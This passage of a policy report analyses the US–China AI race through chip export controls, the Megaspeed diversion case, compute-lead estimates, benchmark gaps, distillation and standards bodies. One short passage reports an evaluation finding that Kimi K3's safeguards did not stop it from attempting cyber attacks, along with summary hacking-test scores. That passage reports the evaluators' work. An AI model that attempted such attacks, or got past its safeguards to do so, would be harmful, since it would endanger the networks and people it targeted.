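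The rule had effects within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks suspended loans for data centres there. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit must have a licence by 17 February 2027, which will be a harder test of the rule. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of those earlier arrangements "contestable", so companies may challenge them.

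Nanos and colleagues point out that the rule still lets Chinese companies build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad. The companies may also be able to stay under the limit by renting smaller numbers of chips from several unconnected data centres, though that would be a poor way to train a large model.

### The Megaspeed case

The best-known case of suspected diversion involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to it, and US and Singaporean officials inspected its premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the case as a criminal investigation, according to a joint statement by the two departments (Department of Commerce and Department of Justice, 2026). The statement also says that prosecutors have charged 17 people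 in six other smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List for 17 months after the inspection. In November 2026, reports of links between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, pressed the government to act. On 23 November BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

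BIS justified the listings by citing a "significant risk" of diversion, a much lower standard than proof of a crime. Megaspeed says it conducted "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), and prosecutors have announced no charges against it.

Accounts differ on why the listing took so long. Unnamed officials told *The New York Times* that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025, and later reports say that the Commerce Department then paused its inquiry. The department says it acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Either way, the case shows that a strict rule can have little effect for a year or more if officials are slow to apply it.

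### China's chips and its own export controls

China's Commerce Ministry opposed the November rule and warned of countermeasures. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson called it "economic coercion", according to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). But Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200s that Washington allows them to buy.

Huawei leads China's effort to replace foreign AI chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes a Chinese analyst who says that chips from Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon can already run many finished models. Training new models is harder. SMIC, China's largest foundry, raised its total capacity by about 10% in the year to September 2026, but that figure covers all kinds of chips, most of them far simpler than AI processors.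 Another analyst in the article says the remaining bottleneck is the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

China is developing its own export controls. On 16 October 2026 it proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not foreign customers who use them through a website or app. It exempts technology already public, and the Commerce Ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. The draft would let China keep selling AI services abroad while controlling which of the underlying methods leave the country.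 It would also give Beijing something new to withhold in a dispute, as it did with rare earths.

### Whether controls protect the US lead

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how two US policies would change the US lead in compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. The lead is the compute installed in the United States divided by the compute available to Chinese companies in any country.

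Under the "transactional" policy, Trump lets Chinese companies rent US chips, but only through large US cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, Washington stops smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. This raises the US lead in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. The results for 2030 depend on how fast China expands its chip production.

| US policy | Lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if China's chip output grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows fast |
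|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The main argument against controls is that they push China to make its own chips. By these figures, even if strict enforcement made fast growth in Chinese output certain and the transactional policy prevented it altogether, the US lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Under any less extreme assumption, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead.

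This result has limits. The estimates stop in 2030, and a self-sufficient Chinese industry could catch up later. Controls might also speed up Chinese production beyond Rhodium's fast case. Strict enforcement may not happen. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree.

The transactional policy has another benefit, not shown in the table, which is that part of China's compute would sit in data centres that US companies run and could switch off. Jensen Huang and others argue that the United States should keep China dependent in this way. The transactional policy is closer to the interdependence in "Competitive Coexistence", while strict enforcement is closer to "Separate Silos". But China's reluctance to buy H200s suggests that it would depend on rented chips only until it had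 enough of its own.

Critics of controls have some evidence. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC made Huawei's main AI chip in 2019, but US restrictions later cut Huawei off from TSMC, and it turned to Chinese factories. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that the controls sped up China's efforts and that US chip companies need foreign sales to pay for their next products. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, judged that rich democracies dominated chips and cloud computing but that China had drawn level in AI models, so a large lead in hardware had not produced a similar lead in what companies build with it. However, Chinese developers were using smuggled and rented US chips at the time, which weakens the case this makes against strict enforcement.

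Supporters of controls point to the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. David Feith estimates in a Hudson Institute paper that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's newest chip still trails an Nvidia model from 2022. If the controls had mainly helped Huawei, the gap should be shrinking. However, comparing single chips overstates China's disadvantage, because Huawei can link more of its chips together. This takes more electricity, but Goujon and colleagues rank China ahead in energy.

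China's "Made in China 2025" plan, released in 2015, aimed to replace foreign chips with domestic ones before any of these rules existed. Controls probably gave that effort more urgency and a guaranteed market, but the H200 episode suggests that lifting them would not end it. On the evidence so far, controls have slowed China's access to compute more than they have sped up its replacement of US chips.

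### Whether a short lead could be decisive

The value of a few years' lead depends partly on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Rhodium describes this as a spectrum. AI companies already use models to write code and make chips run more efficiently, but models cannot yet build their successors without human help. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) will dominate for a century. Anthropic and many supporters of controls expect full self-improvement to give the leader a similar advantage, and think the United States has only a short time to use its lead in compute. Jensen Huang and others see full self-improvement as another step in AI's normal development.

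A hypothetical example shows what they disagree about. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China when its models begin to do AI research by themselves, which makes its research five times as fast. In the six months before China reaches the same stage, US companies make progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. If Chinese research then speeds up just as much, China catches up to that level in another six months. The US lead is still six months, although the gap in ability between the two countries' models has grown. If China has too little compute for that and its research only doubles in speed, the same progress takes it 15 months, and the US lead grows to 15 months.

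Compute could therefore turn a short lead into a longer one, which supports the case for controls. But a 15-month lead is decisive only if the leader can use it to stop the other country from catching up, for instance through cyber attacks or a military advantage, and neither camp has shown that this is possible.

Anthropic also makes an argument for controls that does not depend on a decisive lead. If self-improving AI is dangerous enough to justify limiting how fast it is developed, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. Controls on compute are one way to slow China down. An agreement between the two governments would be another, but nothing they announced at the 2026 summits limits how fast either country develops AI.

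## The contest in AI models and technical standards

US companies still make the most capable AI models, but estimates of their lead over Chinese companies range from a few weeks to about eight months. China leads in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The two countries vote on technical standards in the same committees, but they compete more directly by supplying AI to the rest of the world.

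### Measuring the lead

A common measure of the contest is the capability gap, the time between the first US model reaching a given test score and the first Chinese model matching it. The research group Epoch AI calculates this gap with an index that combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score.

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first models to reason through a problem before answering, came out on 12 September 2024 and scores 136.6 on this index, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scores 139.3, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. But OpenAI had already released o1, which scores 142.7, on 17 December, so R1 scored lower than a US model that was only 34 days old. The margins of error for R1 and o1-mini also overlap, so this one pair of models gives only a rough estimate of the gap between US and Chinese models.

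Epoch AI repeats the comparison for every day since 2023 and treats scores within one point as equal. Up to December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. A newer figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is similar because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the best US models are closed. Epoch AI found that open models have trailed by an average of four months, or eight points, since January 2026. That implies a pace of 24 points a year, compared with the 14 a year that Epoch AI measured for the frontier after September 2024, and when progress speeds up, a gap can grow in points even as it shrinks in months.

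The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) arrived at a longer gap. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the frontier. It used nine benchmarks in five areas and found the model about level with OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025, according to Digital Today. CAISI's method estimates a difficulty for each task and an ability for each model, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten:

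ratio of the odds = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

V4 Pro scored about 200 points more than Kimi K2.5, an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so its odds of solving a task were about 3.2 times K2.5's. If K2.5 had a 50% chance of solving a task, V4 Pro would have about a 76% chance.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 Arena points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026). By March 2026, the US lead was only 2.7%, and Stanford called the gap "effectively closed", according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

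Arena uses the same formula for the odds that users prefer one model's answer to another's. If the best US model had 1,500 points, a lead of 2.7% would be about 40 points, and users would prefer its answers about 56% of the time. In May 2023 that share was at least 85%. The percentage lead means little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model would leave the predictions unchanged but cut the lead from 2.7% to 1.6%.

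### Why the estimates differ

A small difference in scores can correspond to a lag of many months. In late 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored less than 6% below Google's Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch AI's index, yet no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October the firm's estimate was about 3%. Because these estimates are percentages rather than lengths of time, they do not contradict CAISI's figure of eight months.

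The ranking of US and Chinese models also depends on the test. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, beat the best US models at building websites and app interfaces in Arena's tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It did much worse in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested hacking skills that users voting on Arena would not notice. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the strongest US models. In a test with 41 flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest US models did so in 20 cases on average.

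Most estimates of the gap between US and Chinese models compare only public models. In the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one commenter put the true gap at about six months rather than less than two, arguing that Anthropic already had its Mythos model internally in February 2026, while Moonshot probably released Kimi K2.6 within weeks of finishing it. The gap between internal models matters most if companies use their best ones to build the next generation. Public models are the right comparison for a business choosing a product.

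The ranking also changes when price is considered. K3 finished above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking and cost 40% less. But a weaker model with a low price per word can still be expensive per task, because it may need more words or attempts. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, it found them behind US models on both cost and performance.

### The race from 2021 to 2026

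Epoch AI's comparison does not cover the years before 2023. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was later only two to three months behind. The measured gaps changed less than he described.

| Date | Chinese model | Comparison with US models |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First to pass GPT-4 | 14 months after GPT-4 |
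| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Passed o1-mini after four months, but scored below o1 |
| December 2025 | All Chinese models | Still below o3 after eight months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About level with GPT-5 after eight months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in one overall ranking |

R1 persuaded many investors that a US lead in chips might not protect US AI companies. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that it wiped $1 trillion off US technology stocks. Anyone who extended the trend from May 2024 to January 2025 would have expected China to lead by the end of 2025, but the gap then widened again.

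Kimi K3 divided opinion in the same way. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger thezvi replied in *On Kimi K3* that the model does better on benchmarks than in practical use, and that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. The cyber tests support thezvi's view, although they cover only one skill. The UK institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, and The Decoder judged that K3's results fit this pattern.

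Both sides have released new models since. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash appeared in September and Z.AI's GLM-5.4 in November, while OpenAI and Anthropic now sell GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. K3's position in July is therefore weak evidence of the gap in December.

### Open-weight models

Chinese open models accounted for about 41% of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, according to Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026). On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model in the 30 days to early October, processing about 85 trillion tokens (short pieces of text).

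Neither figure measures share of the whole market, because a download may never lead to use and OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices. The Huxiu article found ChatGPT still far ahead among consumers worldwide. It predicted that Chinese models would need another one to two years to match US models on long coding jobs, and two to four years to win steady business customers abroad.

China's advantage also comes from its number of companies, because if one falls behind, another can release the next strong open model. Gul counts three leading US developers against dozens of Chinese ones. CAISI noticed the same depth in November 2025, when it found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the best Chinese model so far, though still behind the US leaders.

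US companies have tried to compete. Meta released its open-weight Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, but it scored 132.7 on Epoch AI's index, below DeepSeek's R1 from that January. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August. It scored 139.6, well below the 145.3 of a larger Qwen model that Alibaba had released less than two weeks earlier.

Open weights also limit what either government can control. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber attacks. A company cannot recall copies of a model's weights once it has published them.

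### Distillation

US companies and officials say that part of China's progress comes from distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Distillation lets a developer pay for each difficult answer once and reuse it many times, but it transfers only selected skills from one model to the other.

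Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic called for tighter export controls in July 2026 and said unauthorised distillation was helping Chinese rivals close the gap. That month US officials told Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some of this distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitment. In September Washington publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation "on an industrial scale".

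Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people who know Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Recent delays suggest that distillation matters a good deal to at least one company. According to a Reuters source cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI missed its November target for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because US companies had become better at blocking distillation. The new US limits on remote access to chips could push the release into 2027.

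Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. The average age of its newest model would then rise from three months to at least six. Its average lag behind the US frontier would therefore grow by at least three months, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on its release day as before. Other Chinese companies could release models in the meantime, but the same curbs affect them too.

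CNBC reported in November that the curbs on chips and distillation could widen the gap through 2027, and Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecom expert, agreed that it "could persist for quite some time", according to Tao. The headline of *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months. That would be much longer than Zhang's two to three months but only slightly longer than CAISI's eight. Chinese companies are adapting. Moonshot has started to distil models from Google and Meta because OpenAI and Anthropic are shutting it out, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

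In "Competitive Coexistence", the NIC expected rivals to use "corporate espionage" instead of war. Ordinary distillation does not fit that description well, because it uses answers that a company sells to its customers, not secrets, and the Shanghai researchers published what they had done. Distillation may break a contract, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, but it is not illegal in itself. Using false identities to get around a ban is closer to espionage, and stealing a model's unpublished weights would clearly qualify. The dispute is better evidence that the two countries lack the scenario's "mutually accepted rules", because they do not agree on what counts as theft.

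### How an international AI standard is made

The NIC also expected rivalry to spread to standards bodies. Two of the largest, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), set up a joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. The American National Standards Institute runs the committee's secretariat, and the committee first met in Beijing in 2018.

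A country's standards body usually proposes a new standard. If enough members support the idea and offer experts, a working group writes a draft, which members then discuss and vote on. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 countries vote, eight can block a draft. The United States and China have one vote each, so neither can pass or stop a standard alone. They gain more influence by writing proposals and supplying experts, because most members react to a text someone else has drafted.

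SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage the risks of the AI it builds or uses. It does not require chips or models from any particular country. Such standards are voluntary unless a government or a large customer demands them. The European Union therefore has influence too, since the National Intelligence Council noted that countries outside it often model their standards and regulations on EU policies.

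Both governments treat standards as a contest. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 accused Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. China's own plan, published three days later, called for faster work on AI standards through ISO, IEC and the UN's telecommunications agency. The NIC was right about the rivalry, but so far the two countries are competing inside shared institutions.

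A company's design can also become a standard without a vote, if enough developers adopt it. DeepSeek's service accepts requests in a format that OpenAI created, so a programmer can switch between the two companies' services with few changes. This makes it easier for Chinese companies to win customers from American ones, and harder for companies in either country to keep customers from leaving.

### Two programmes for the rest of the world

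In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete AI systems. Groups of US companies can offer a foreign customer chips, data systems, models, security and applications in one package, with help from federal lenders. Three days later Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai, to coordinate AI rules and help poorer countries get access to the technology.

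The two approaches create different kinds of dependence. A country that buys a complete US system relies on US suppliers for repairs, updates and new chips, which Washington could cut off. A country that downloads a Chinese open-weight model can keep using it whatever Beijing does, although it may still want the next version. Chinese models may therefore spread faster but give China less leverage. US export controls also work against the US programme, because advanced chips going to Malaysia or Brazil now require licences, which makes American systems harder for companies there to buy.

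In the scenario, the US-led community stands for open information and the Chinese-led one for state control. But Chinese AI companies publish their models' weights, while the leading US companies keep theirs secret. A model with open weights can still be censored, and CAISI criticised DeepSeek's models for this in 2025. Even so, a company may choose a Chinese model because it is cheap and easy to adapt, without sharing China's political values.

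The NIC's chapter on international affairs describes this better than the scenario does. The NIC expected China to build its own software platforms and possibly more divided systems in some regions, but it also expected regional powers to play the two rivals off against each other. A company in Indonesia or Brazil can run a Chinese model on Nvidia chips and use a US model for harder tasks. For now, the two countries have overlapping groups of customers rather than communities. That would change if each began selling AI only to buyers that did not use the other's.
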